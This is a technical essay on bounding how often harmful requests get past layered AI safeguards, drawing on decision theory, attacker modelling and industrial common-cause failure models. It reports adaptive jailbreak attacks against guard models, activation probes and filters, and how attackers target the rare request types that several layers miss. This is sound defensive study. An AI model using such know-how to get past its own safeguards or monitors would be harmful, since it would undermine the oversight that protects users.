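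With three layers, even knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine the stack's joint miss rate. Suppose every pair in the running example has zero correlation. Then 5 of the 1,000 attempts get past both classifiers, and the monitor might catch all of them or none. The joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5%, although multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.1%.

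### From a range to a decision

Somebody who accepts the range still needs a reason to act on its upper end. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) supply one with the decision theory in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They begin with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. They tend not to care which colour they bet on, but prefer urn A.

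No single probability for urn B explains this preference. Somebody who thinks that black has less than an even chance in urn B must think that red has more than an even chance, and should then prefer red from urn B to any bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability. They consider a set of probabilities instead, and judge each bet by the lowest expected utility that any member of the set gives it:

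$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

Here $f$ is the act, $u$ measures how good its outcomes are, and $C$ is the set of probability distributions. The person chooses the act with the highest minimum expected utility, a rule called maxmin expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences have this form exactly when they meet five conditions. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who likes two acts equally likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. This might appeal because tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from Urn B gives an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

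Suppose the example stack faces 1,000 harmful attempts a year, each success does one unit of harm, and releasing the system brings $b$ units of benefit. If $q$ is the joint miss rate, the expected value of release is $b - 1000q$. The lowest expected value in the range is $b - 50$, so an assessor who follows maxmin expected utility would release the system only if the benefit exceeded 50 units, while one who assumed independence would release it if the benefit exceeded 1 unit. Their decisions differ only when the benefit is between 1 and 50 units.

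The worst-case default comes from applying maxmin expected utility to the largest possible $C$, which includes every overlap consistent with the miss rates. The theorem doesn't establish that an assessor should be averse to uncertainty, or which distributions belong in $C$. An assessor who was sure that a pattern filter and a language model couldn't overlap completely could exclude that possibility and get a lower figure.

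Maximin, a stricter relative of this rule, has a bad reputation. People who follow it judge every option by its worst possible outcome and ignore the probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls used it in his theory of justice, and the economist John Harsanyi attacked it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid local job or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, a New Yorker who followed maximin would have to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi says that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street.

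Maximin would treat a safeguard stack that misses one attempt in a million the same as one that misses half of them, because the worst outcome is the same. The worst-case default avoids this problem because it keeps the measured miss rates and assumes the worst only about how the misses overlap. A stack whose best layer misses 0.5% of attempts therefore gets ten times the credit of one whose best layer misses 5%.

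Part of Harsanyi's objection still applies, though. He considers it irrational to let a decision depend entirely on an unlikely possibility, and complete overlap between a pattern filter and a language model may well be one. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2019* (2019), a page of course notes, gives what its author considers Rawls's better defence: the people choosing can't estimate the probabilities, so the risk could be very small or very large, and it would be foolish to take it. That defence suits a stack of new layers that nobody has tested together. It becomes less convincing as people publish joint test results for similar layers, because assessors can then begin to estimate how likely heavy overlap is.

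Harsanyi also concedes that maximin gives reasonable decisions when it does about as well as maximising expected utility. Suppose the example system brings 20 units of benefit. If the expected joint miss rate were above 2%, an assessor who maximised expected utility and one who assumed the worst case would both hold the system back. Below 2%, only the second would hold it back, giving up some expected benefit.

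### When the miss rates are wrong

The worst-case default assumes the worst about overlap, but people often apply it with a best estimate of each miss rate, so the bound can still be too low. Suppose the output classifier's miss rate is estimated at 5% but is really 15%. The input classifier, at 10%, then has the smallest miss rate, and the bound on the stack's miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

Treating miss rates and overlap differently is somewhat justified, since developers usually measure miss rates and seldom measure overlap. But a measured rate is uncertain too. Ferson and colleagues' bounds also work when each miss rate is a range, and the assessor then takes the smallest of the upper limits. If the output classifier missed 50 of 1,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 3.8% to 6.5%, so the bound for the stack rises to 6.5%.

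This correction covers only sampling error. A rise from 5% to 15% is more likely to happen because real attempts differ from those in the test. Yang's rule layer, for instance, did far worse on the collection that its standard rules weren't written for. An assessor who wants a real upper limit therefore needs results from attempts that the layer's developers didn't have in mind, or must add a margin by judgement. The independence assumption has the same weakness. If the output classifier's miss rate triples, the product of the three rates also triples, from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is still far below the share of attempts that the layers might let through.

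### Caution on top of caution

If assessors take a cautious value for everything they don't know, they may end up with a figure that nobody believes. Suppose the best estimates for a system are 100 harmful attempts a year, a joint miss rate of 1%, and a 10% chance that a successful attempt leads to serious harm. Multiplying them gives one serious harm every ten years. If the assessor instead uses 300 attempts, 5% and 50%, the result is 7.5 serious harms a year, 75 times as many. Each cautious value may be reasonable, but people who see the result may ignore it or divide it by a number they choose themselves.

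A developer who underestimates how skilled its attackers are could also underestimate the number of attempts, the joint miss rate and the chance of serious harm. The usual view that these bad cases are unlikely to occur together assumes that the errors are independent, which is the point in dispute. If they were independent and each cautious value had a one-in-twenty chance of being true, all three would be true only once in 8,000 cases. Nobody should assume without evidence that the combination is that improbable.

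Still, a single cautious total of 7.5 harms a year doesn't show whether the overlap between layers matters more than the number of attempts. It would be better to report the best estimate next to the cautious one and show how much each assumption contributes to the difference. In this example, the joint miss rate and the chance of harm each raise the total fivefold, and the number of attempts raises it threefold. The developer could then see that measuring overlap might correct an overestimate of up to fivefold. The hope that wide ranges will encourage better data depends on this breakdown and on somebody being able to collect the data. Where nobody can, the cautious figure may stay in place for years.

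### Ranking two designs

The bound can also favour the worse of two designs. Suppose a developer is choosing between two pairs of layers. The first pair are near copies that each miss 9% of attempts, and 8% get past both. The second pair are unlike layers that each miss 10%, but only 1% get past both. Under worst-case dependence, the combined miss rate is 9% for the near copies and 10% for the unlike layers. The near copies therefore look slightly better, although they let through eight times as many attempts.

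This is a serious problem if people use the bound to choose between designs, but assuming independence instead doesn't solve it. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.81% for the near copies and 1% for the unlike layers, so the near copies still look safer. Any rule that uses only the separate miss rates and prefers lower ones will rank the pairs wrongly in the same way. To see the difference between the pairs, an assessor needs some information about how much the layers' misses overlap.

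*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for choosing one option over another. The choice is objectively rational if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high as the other's under every probability distribution in the set. It is subjectively rational if the chosen option's lowest expected utility is at least as high as the other's lowest. An assessor who knows only the miss rates can't rank the two pairs by the first standard, because either pair might overlap less. The near copies rank higher by the second standard. The first result is more useful to a designer because it shows that the miss rates aren't enough to choose between the pairs.

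Once the developer has built both pairs, it can test them and claim more credit for the better one. If 10 of 1,000 attempts got past both unlike layers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.8%, well below the 9% bound for the near copies. Before testing, the developer has to rely on engineering judgement about which layers are likely to fail on different attempts. The default allows this as long as the developer doesn't claim the judgement as measured risk reduction.

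### What refusal costs

Holding back a safe system can do harm too. Researchers lose a useful tool, and some people may turn to a competitor with weaker safeguards. A tool that finds security flaws might have let a hospital fix its software before an attack. The worst-case default doesn't account for these harms, because it only determines how much risk reduction a developer may claim. In the earlier example, somebody weighs the benefit at the next stage, by comparing $b$ with 50.

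But that comparison is fair only if the assessor treats both options alike. The calculation assumed the worst about releasing the system but gave refusal a fixed value of zero. If refusal might also lead to severe harm, an assessor who follows maxmin expected utility must consider its worst case too. The third step of the precautionary argument is also weaker, because a delay that leaves a hospital open to attack may be as hard to undo as a bad release.

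Minimax regret, another rule for choosing without probabilities, directly counts the benefit lost by refusing. The rule, which *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) attributes to the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose the example system's benefit, $b$, is less than 50 units. If the layers overlap completely, releasing the system falls $50-b$ units short of refusing. If no attempt gets past all three layers, refusing falls $b$ units short of releasing. Minimax regret therefore favours release once the benefit exceeds 25 units, half of what maxmin expected utility requires. Assessors using the two rules accept the same 5% bound and disagree only about how much a missed benefit should count.

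## Does an attacker who optimizes bring about the worst case?

The analysis so far has treated harmful attempts as a fixed set, as if they arrived by chance. But attackers choose their attempts and can keep changing a request until it gets through. If they look for requests that every layer misses, they may find some even when the layers seldom failed together in tests. An assessor might therefore ignore the measured overlap and assume worst-case dependence.

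An attacker can push the layers' miss rates far above those a developer measured on ordinary attempts, and the stack can then do worse than the worst-case default predicts from those measurements. But even a strong attack may not make the misses overlap completely, because a change that gets a request past one layer may make it easier for another to catch.

### Attackers choose what the layers face

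In the running example, the joint miss rate is 0.1% under independence and 5% under worst-case dependence. An attacker who sends random requests of the kind in the test would need about 1,000 tries on average to succeed in the first case and 20 in the second. If the developer bans the account after ten tries, the attacker's chance of success is about 1% in the first case and 40% in the second, so the overlap between the safeguards' misses matters a great deal. If failed tries carry no penalty, less overlap only delays the attacker, who can then reuse whatever worked.

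*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses a common objection to redundancy, that anyone who can defeat one defence can easily defeat a copy of it. The paper considers the Internet's 13 root name servers, which computers rely on to look up addresses. The service can keep running even if only one server still works. Accidental faults at different sites are close to independent, but how much the extra servers help against an attacker depends on the attacker's method. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of attacking one. If all the servers share a flaw that opens a back door, attacking all of them takes little more effort than attacking one.

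Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is useful even against deliberate attacks. The attacker may know what is coming, but the system's owner doesn't and has to reason about what is likely. They apply the covariance formula for unlike layers to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. The formula weights each attack by the probability that it comes next. Attackers control those weights, so they can change both the detectors' miss rates and the covariance without changing the detectors.

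A covariance measured on a fixed test set therefore describes only that set. Yang found almost no overlap between rules and language-model judges on actions written in advance, but warns that this does not protect against an attack aimed at the actions that both miss.

Brown and Cox (2011) object more strongly in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They criticise the US Department of Homeland Security for estimating terrorism risk with methods that engineers developed for nuclear reactor accidents. An attacker, unlike an earthquake, can investigate several plans and pick the best.

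In one of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender hasn't prepared for it. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each. A conventional analyst would expect the attacker to choose B and would spend the whole budget defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it wouldn't and that they would switch to A. Defending against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

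Past success rates can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine records in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. Skilled attackers had nearly always used A. They succeeded in half of those attempts, but in 10 of their 11 attempts with B. Unskilled attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Both groups would do better with B, although A has the higher success rate in the combined records. Similarly, a safeguard could have a low recorded miss rate for some kind of request only because few capable people had tried requests of that kind.

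Brown and Cox, replying to a critic, say that trying to allow for what attackers know may be worse than useless when attackers know things that the analysts don't. They recommend listing the attack probabilities that are consistent with the evidence and choosing the defence with the lowest maximum expected loss. This is the same kind of rule as maxmin expected utility, but Brown and Cox's probabilities describe what attackers will do, while those behind the worst-case default describe how much the layers' misses overlap. Their argument gives an assessor as much reason to distrust the measured miss rates as the measured overlap, and the default corrects only for overlap.

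### When the smallest miss rate is a real limit

Whether the worst-case default holds against an attacker depends on where its miss rates come from. Let $a$ be an attack, meaning any way of producing harmful attempts. Let $p_i(a)$ be the share of those attempts that layer $i$ misses, and $s(a)$ the share that gets past the whole stack. The upper Fréchet bound then gives

$$s(a)\le \min_i\, p_i(a).$$

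This holds for any attack, even if the attacker knows exactly how the layers work. But every miss rate in it must come from the same attack $a$.

A developer doesn't know which attack will come. Let $p_i^*$ be the highest miss rate that any attack available to the attacker could achieve against layer $i$. Since $p_i(a)$ can never exceed $p_i^*$,

$$s(a)\le \min_i\, p_i^*.$$

No attack can get through the stack more often than the best attack on any single layer gets past that layer. If the strongest layer stops 95% of attempts even under the best possible attack, at most 5% get through the stack. The smallest miss rate under such attacks is therefore a valid upper limit for the stack, however much the layers' misses overlap.

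The worst-case default usually has neither of these minimums to work with. It takes the smallest miss rate on a test set $t$, or $\min_i p_i(t)$, and $s(a)$ can exceed that when $a$ is stronger than $t$. Suppose the 1,000 attempts in the running example include 50 of a rare type that both classifiers handle badly:

| Type of attempt | Number in the test | Missed by the input classifier | Missed by the output classifier | Most that can get past both |
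|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 57 | 19 | 2% |
| Rare | 50 | 43 | 31 | 62% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5% |

The overall miss rates are still 10% and 5%, so the worst-case default still gives 5%. But an attacker who sends only the rare type would succeed between 48% and 62% of the time, because the classifiers miss 43 and 31 of the same 50 attempts and must therefore share between 24 and 31 misses. The default underestimates this attacker's success rate even though it assumes the greatest possible overlap in misses.

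Littlewood and Strigini's remedy is to measure miss rates separately for each type of attack. If a share $w_j$ of attacks are of type $j$, and two detectors $A$ and $B$ miss shares $Q_{A|j}$ and $Q_{B|j}$ of them, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) \le \sum_j w_j \min(Q_{A|j},\,Q_{B|j}).$$

When attackers can choose the type, the developer should replace this weighted average with the largest of the separate minimums, which is 62% in the example. That changes which weakness to fix first. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar difference in a model of dividing a limited budget between sites. The best policy against chance events is to spend where the money has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. A developer facing attackers should therefore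 work on the rare type even if it hardly ever appears in ordinary traffic.

The limit also assumes that each layer receives the same text in the stack as it did when tested alone. Some safeguards change the request, for instance by adding instructions or rewording it, so the next layer receives a different text. A rewording might remove the phrase that the next layer would have caught. The second layer's miss rate can then be higher in the stack than alone, and the smallest separate rate is no longer an upper limit on the stack's miss rate. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring each layer on the text that reaches it in the stack.

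### Getting past one layer can mean getting caught by another

Even when $\min_i p_i^*$ is a valid limit, an attacker may not reach it. Suppose one layer catches every request that names a dangerous substance, and another catches every request that hides its meaning in a code. An attacker can always get past the first layer by using a code and past the second by writing plainly, so both layers have a $p_i^*$ of 100%, and the limit for the stack is also 100%. But if every harmful request must be either plain or coded, none gets through the stack.

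Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, where designers make each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. They don't expect it to work perfectly, but partial success is still valuable. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 test attempts are plain and 500 are coded. The input classifier misses 5 plain and 95 coded attempts, and the output classifier misses 45 plain and 5 coded ones. Their overall miss rates are again 10% and 5%, but at most 1% of either type can get past both. An attacker who could choose only between the two types would succeed at most 1% of the time, compared with 5% under the worst-case default.

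Attackers can also search within a type for requests that work, and narrow the search to a single request. A layer that always gives the same verdict on the same text misses that request either every time or never. The attacker's success then depends on whether there is a request that all the layers miss, and on how hard it is to find. Few joint misses in a test suggest that such requests are rare among attempts like those tested, but some may still exist.

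Whether an attacker who optimizes brings about the worst case depends on how much the layers together constrain the attacker, so it can't be settled by reasoning alone. Researchers have defeated complete safeguard pipelines as well as single safeguards, so adding layers doesn't rule out a successful attack.

### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured what happens when an attacker adapts to each safeguard and then to the assembled stack. They used two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat, and 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. They ran each automated attack three times with different random seeds, giving 300 attempts per safeguard.

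Their stack had seven safeguards. One was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers. Two probes read the target model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. A likelihood filter flagged text to which the target model assigned low probability, and a simpler statistic detected unusual tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text). A refusal prompt added instructions encouraging the model to refuse. The last safeguard, an aggregator, sent several slightly altered copies of each request to the model and returned an answer from the majority.

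Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. Shared vulnerable behaviours are behaviours an attacker can elicit past each safeguard separately, using a different request for each. Shared failure on one input means that two safeguards both miss the same request. Success against the assembled stack is what an attacker achieves by targeting all the safeguards together while they are all running.

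None of these can replace another. Suppose an attacker uses one wording to get phishing advice past a filter and another to get it past a guard model. Phishing is then a shared vulnerable behaviour, but the safeguards need not share a failure on either input, because the guard may catch the first wording and the filter the second. The two attacks also don't show whether the attacker could find a third wording that passes both. The Fréchet bounds and the covariance formula need results for both safeguards on the same inputs, so they don't apply to separate attacks.

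The main result on shared vulnerable behaviours comes from attacks on Vicuna with no safeguard. The first attack method succeeded on 74% of behaviours, and the correlation between the results of repeated runs averaged 0.620, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. With no safeguard present, this correlation came from the behaviours, the attack and the grading. The 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the average for repeated runs, which varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs.

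The safeguards' results were therefore far from independent, but the experiment couldn't show that any pair shared a weakness beyond what repeated attacks produced. Much of the association arose because some behaviours were easier to elicit than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the attack succeeded on each behaviour without a safeguard, the average correlation among those 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34%.

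A behaviour's difficulty has the same role here as difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but an attacker who wants a particular behaviour can't switch to an easier one. A success rate averaged over 100 behaviours may therefore be far above or below the rate for the behaviour a given attacker wants.

To measure shared failure on one input, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent each of 800 requests from one of the three runs to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked nothing. Both passed on the model's own answers, so they had a correlation of exactly 1, which would otherwise suggest worst-case dependence. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800. The guard blocked 786, including nearly all the requests that the attack had adapted to other safeguards. Requests aimed at the likelihood filter succeeded against that filter 68% of the time, but only 2% against the guard.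 Here an attack that got past one layer usually failed against another it hadn't targeted.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked whole stacks. The table compares the results with two figures that a developer could obtain without attacking the whole stack. The composed estimate is the share of behaviours on which separate attacks had succeeded against every safeguard in the stack. The worst-case figure, in the last column, is the attack's success rate against the strongest safeguard alone.

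| Target and stack | Composed estimate | Attack on the assembled stack | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Vicuna, likelihood filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Vicuna, both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Vicuna, middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Vicuna, token statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |
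| Llama-2, all seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The attack succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison when the stack included the guard. In every other row, the composed estimate was too low. For the six safeguards on Vicuna, it was 10 percentage points too low, while the worst-case figure was 8 points too high. Multiplying the six separate success rates would give 14%, but that counts the target model's own refusals six times.

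Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the composed estimate and the measured result to interactions between the safeguards. But chance differences between attack runs could explain much of it. If two runs against Vicuna with no safeguard each had a 74% success rate, and their correlation was 0.620, both would succeed on only about 67% of behaviours. A developer who composed those two runs would claim a 7-point improvement without having added any safeguards. The gaps for the four pairs in the table were similar, at 7 to 9 points.

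The stack's handling of 100 harmless requests gives clearer evidence of interaction. When the safeguards ran separately on Vicuna, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of the requests. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change what the model generates, and the same kind of interaction could make a stack miss more harmful requests. Here, the interaction made the stack stricter, and Alotaibi and Ahmed don't show that it also let more attacks through.

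The results for pairs don't show that an attacker can make two effective safeguards fail on the same requests, because none of the four pairs had two safeguards that each clearly reduced the attack's success. Adding a second safeguard never brought the attack's success below that of the stronger one alone, and in three pairs success was 1 to 3 points higher, which is within sampling error. This is consistent with the worst-case default, but most of these safeguards did almost nothing against this attack, and two layers that stop nothing give no protection under any assumption about overlap. The attack succeeded somewhat less often against the six-layer stack than against its strongest safeguard alone, but the confidence intervals overlap (51–62% for the stack and 59–70% for the safeguard).

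The experiment is much more informative about miss rates. The middle probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original form, but none of those the attack had adapted to it. If a developer had tested the six safeguards, without the guard, on unmodified requests, some of them would have let only 3% succeed. Under the worst-case default, the developer would have credited the stack with that figure, but the adaptive attack succeeded 57% of the time.

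Testing with one adaptive attack doesn't solve the problem either. The guard seemed by far the best safeguard because the first attack method got past it only 3% of the time. A second method got past it 19% of the time, even though it evaluated about a thirtieth as many candidate requests. The second method did worse against the other safeguards, probably because it evaluated fewer requests.

The second method had its lowest success rate, 7%, against the refusal prompt. The worst-case figure for the seven safeguards is therefore 3% under the first method and 7% under the second. An attacker who used both methods would have got past the guard on 64 of 300 attempts, or 21%. If the developer attacked the guard alone with both methods, it could defend no figure lower than 21%, and a third method might raise that figure again.

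The grading may also have made some of these success rates too low. A language model judged which answers were harmful. One author checked 618 answers, most of them hard cases, and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with the automated graders' 402. The experiment also covers only single requests to two small, old models, so its percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for a current commercial stack.

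Attacking the assembled stack directly avoids any assumption about overlap, but the result still depends on the attack. On Llama-2, the first method succeeded against the unprotected model on about 15% of behaviours. When Alotaibi and Ahmed aimed it at the aggregator, the requests it found succeeded against the unprotected model on 42% of behaviours. None of the 300 attempts against the seven-layer stack on Llama-2 succeeded, but they report only that the attack found no way through within its search budget.

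## Can a common-cause factor stand in for the worst case?

Engineers who calculate the reliability of redundant safety equipment often assume a level of dependence between none and the worst case. They assume that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, called the beta factor, has a cause that also disables the other components, and that the remaining failures are unrelated. If AI safeguards had a suitable beta factor, an assessor could apply it to the layers' miss rates and give a stack more credit than the worst case allows, without first testing how much the misses overlap.

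### Splitting the misses

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a field study of oil and gas installations, explains the model. One of its examples is a pipe with two similar valves. If the oil carries more sand than usual, the sand may wear down both valves until they fail together. The sand is the root cause, and the valves' similarity and shared location are the coupling factors that allow it to disable both. In a safeguard stack, the root cause might be a request in a rare language, and the coupling factor might be training data that contains little of that language.

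If a component fails at rate $\lambda$, the model puts $\beta\lambda$ down to shared causes and $(1-\beta)\lambda$ to private ones. For safeguards, the miss rate $p$ takes the place of the failure rate. All $n$ layers of the same kind miss an attempt if a shared cause is present or if their private misses happen to coincide:

$$P(\text{all miss}) \approx \beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,p\bigr]^n.$$

Suppose two such layers each miss 10% of attempts and $\beta$ is 0.1. The shared part is 1%, and each private part is 9%. The private misses coincide on 0.81% of attempts, so the joint miss rate is about 1.8%, compared with 1% under independence and 10% in the worst case. A third layer of the same kind lowers it to 1.07% and a fourth to 1.01%, but adding layers cannot bring it below the shared 1%.

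The layers in the running example miss 10%, 5% and 20% of attempts, so an assessor has to choose a rate to multiply by $\beta$. With the smallest rate, the shared part is 0.5% and the private parts add 0.07%, so the joint miss rate is about 0.57%. With the geometric mean of the three rates, which is 10%, the shared part is 1% and the joint miss rate is about 1.1%. The same layers and beta factor therefore give a 175-fold reduction under the first convention and a 93-fold reduction under the second.

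Engineers built the model for like components, which all have the same failure rate, so it doesn't specify which miss rate to multiply by $\beta$ when the rates differ. Using the geometric mean can give impossible results. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, it would make the shared part 6% of attempts, more than the 5% that the output classifier misses in total. Using the smallest miss rate never causes this problem, and with a $\beta$ of 1 it gives exactly the worst case, so it is the better convention for comparing the two rules.

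### Shared causes that spare some layers

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. Hauge and colleagues point out that real events sometimes disable only a few of them, and the same is true of safeguards. In the example of easy and hard attempts that followed Eckhardt and Lee's model, two layers with 10% miss rates had a joint miss rate of 8.3%. A $\beta$ of about 0.83 reproduces that figure, but the beta-factor model would then keep the joint miss rate at 8.3% however many layers the developer added. In the example, the rate fell to 7.5% with three layers and 6.9% with four.

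Two extensions allow for shared failures that disable only some components. In the multiple Greek letter model, $\beta$ becomes the probability that a component's failure extends to at least one other, $\gamma$ is the probability that a failure shared by two extends to a third, and so on, with a new factor for each further component. The alpha-factor model instead uses the share of failure events that disabled exactly one component, exactly two, or more.

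Suppose a group of three components has had 100 failure events, of which 90 disabled one component, 6 disabled two and 4 disabled all three. The alpha factors are then 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The events caused 114 component failures. Of these, 24 occurred in events that disabled more than one component, so $\beta$ is 24/114, or 0.21. Of those 24, 12 occurred in events that disabled all three, so $\gamma$ is 0.5. If each component fails 10% of the time, a shared cause disables all three about 1% of the time, half what the beta-factor model would give.

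These models need records of how many components each event disabled. Such records are often so sparse that analysts combine them with a prior on the alpha factors.

### Where industry gets its values

The nuclear industry has collected the most data on common-cause failures. US analysts follow guidelines from 1998, NUREG/CR-5485, and use parameter estimates from a national database of these failures. Schroeder (2015), in *Common Cause Failure Data and Alpha Factor Modeling*, describes how Idaho National Laboratory finds events for the database. Staff read the reports that plant operators file, along with an industry database of equipment failures, and pick out events in which one cause may have disabled several components. A coder then judges how many components each event affected. Hauge and colleagues mention an international project that has collected such events since 1994 and covers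 nine countries.

Analysts apply common-cause estimates to groups of components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns that uncertainties in this modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, so a borrowed factor can be too high as well as too low.

When engineers have few failure records, they use scoring methods. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that analysts of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors normally get their beta factors from such methods, although there had been recent pressure to consider alpha factors.

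The best-known scoring method is a checklist in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, part of an international standard for electronic safety systems. The IEC (2010) describes the annex as a method for hardware-related common-cause failures. According to Hauge and colleagues, the checklist has about 40 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as physical separation, diversity of technology and staff training. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor, which is between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, the units that determine whether the system acts, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

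Hauge and colleagues doubt that 10% is always high enough. They also find the checklist insensitive, because an engineer usually has to improve the answers to several questions before the beta factor changes. Moving two redundant components further apart might therefore leave the beta factor unchanged.

Earlier beta factors for the petroleum industry came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear figures. A review of about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations compared assumed values with operating experience. It recommends beta factors of 11% to 20% for the main types of equipment, up from 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. In the running example, raising $\beta$ from 5% to 12% roughly doubles the joint miss rate, from 0.34% to 0.67%.

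Even field data don't determine a single value. Among 346 level transmitters, which measure how full a vessel is, 54 had dangerous failures that automatic checks hadn't detected. Thirteen of those failures belonged to three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Counting every affected transmitter gives a beta factor of 24%, counting each event as a double failure gives 13%, and assuming that the transmitters work in groups of nine gives 18%. Also, for some types of equipment, certain installations had no common-cause events while others had a great many.

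### A limit that no added layer can lower

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a July preprint that proposes an architecture for AI guardrails, uses a related model but measures the shared part differently. Let $B$ be an event that may defeat every layer, and suppose that it occurs on at most a share $g$ of attempts. On all other attempts, the layers miss independently, and layer $i$ misses at most a share $p_i$. Splitting the attempts into those with and without the event gives

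$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(B)\,P(\text{all miss}\mid B) + P(\text{not }B)\,P(\text{all miss}\mid\text{not }B).$$

The worst that can happen during the event is that every layer misses, so the first conditional probability is at most 1. Without the event, independence makes the second at most the product of the miss rates. The total is highest when the event is as common as the assumption allows, and therefore

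$$P(\text{all miss}) \le g + (1-g)\prod_i p_i.$$

With a $g$ of 1%, the bound for the running example is 1.1%. A fourth layer that missed 10% of attempts would lower it only to 1.01%, and no further layer could take it below 1%. If the developer needs to show a joint miss rate below 0.5%, better classifiers can't achieve that until $g$ itself is below 0.5%. Eslamimehr presents this as the formal argument for using layers with different vendors, training data and kinds of input.

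A beta factor is a share of a layer's misses, while $g$ is a share of all attempts. In the running example, the output classifier misses 5% of attempts, so a $g$ of 1% corresponds to a beta factor of 0.2.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the layers miss independently whenever the event is absent. In the example with 100 hard attempts out of 1,000, this holds only if the event includes all the hard ones. Then $g$ is 10% and the bound is slightly above the worst case of 10%, although the true joint miss rate for two layers is 8.3%. If difficulty varies gradually across attempts, there may be no small set of attempts whose removal leaves the misses independent.

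Eslamimehr treats $g$ as something developers must measure, using red-team exercises and tests of how the layers perform as inputs change. But a developer who ran all the layers on enough attempts to put an upper limit on $g$ would also have measured the joint miss rate and wouldn't need the formula. The formula is more useful for shared events that never appear in the tests. If server logs record outages that switch off all three safeguards for 0.2% of requests, the developer can add that 0.2% to whatever miss rate the tests support. The worst-case figure for the stack should also rise, from 5% to about 5.2%, because nobody measured the miss rates during an outage.

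### What factor do AI safeguards have?

Yang's counts for language-model judges and text-pattern rules can be used to calculate common-cause factors for AI safeguards. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions in the test. They missed 29 of the same actions, so each judge missed 49% of what the other missed. The rule layer missed only 7 of Opus's 59, or 12%.

These shares include some overlap that would occur by chance, so they aren't beta factors. A layer that misses 13% of all actions should also miss about 13% of the ones that Opus misses, even if nothing connects the two. The last column of the table gives the beta factor that reproduces the measured joint miss rate once the model accounts for this chance overlap.

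| Pair | Misses by the layer with fewer | Missed by both | Share repeated | Share expected by chance | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 | 29 | 49% | 11% | 0.46 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 | 49 | 83% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Rules and Opus | 59 | 7 | 12% | 13% | 0 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 | 10 | 13% | 17% | 0 |

Treating the 12% as a beta factor would be a mistake, because the model would then count the chance overlap twice. It would put the joint miss rate of the rules and Opus at 2.3%, when the measured rate was 1.3%. An assessor who made this mistake might be reassured that 12% is close to the beta factors for shutdown valves.

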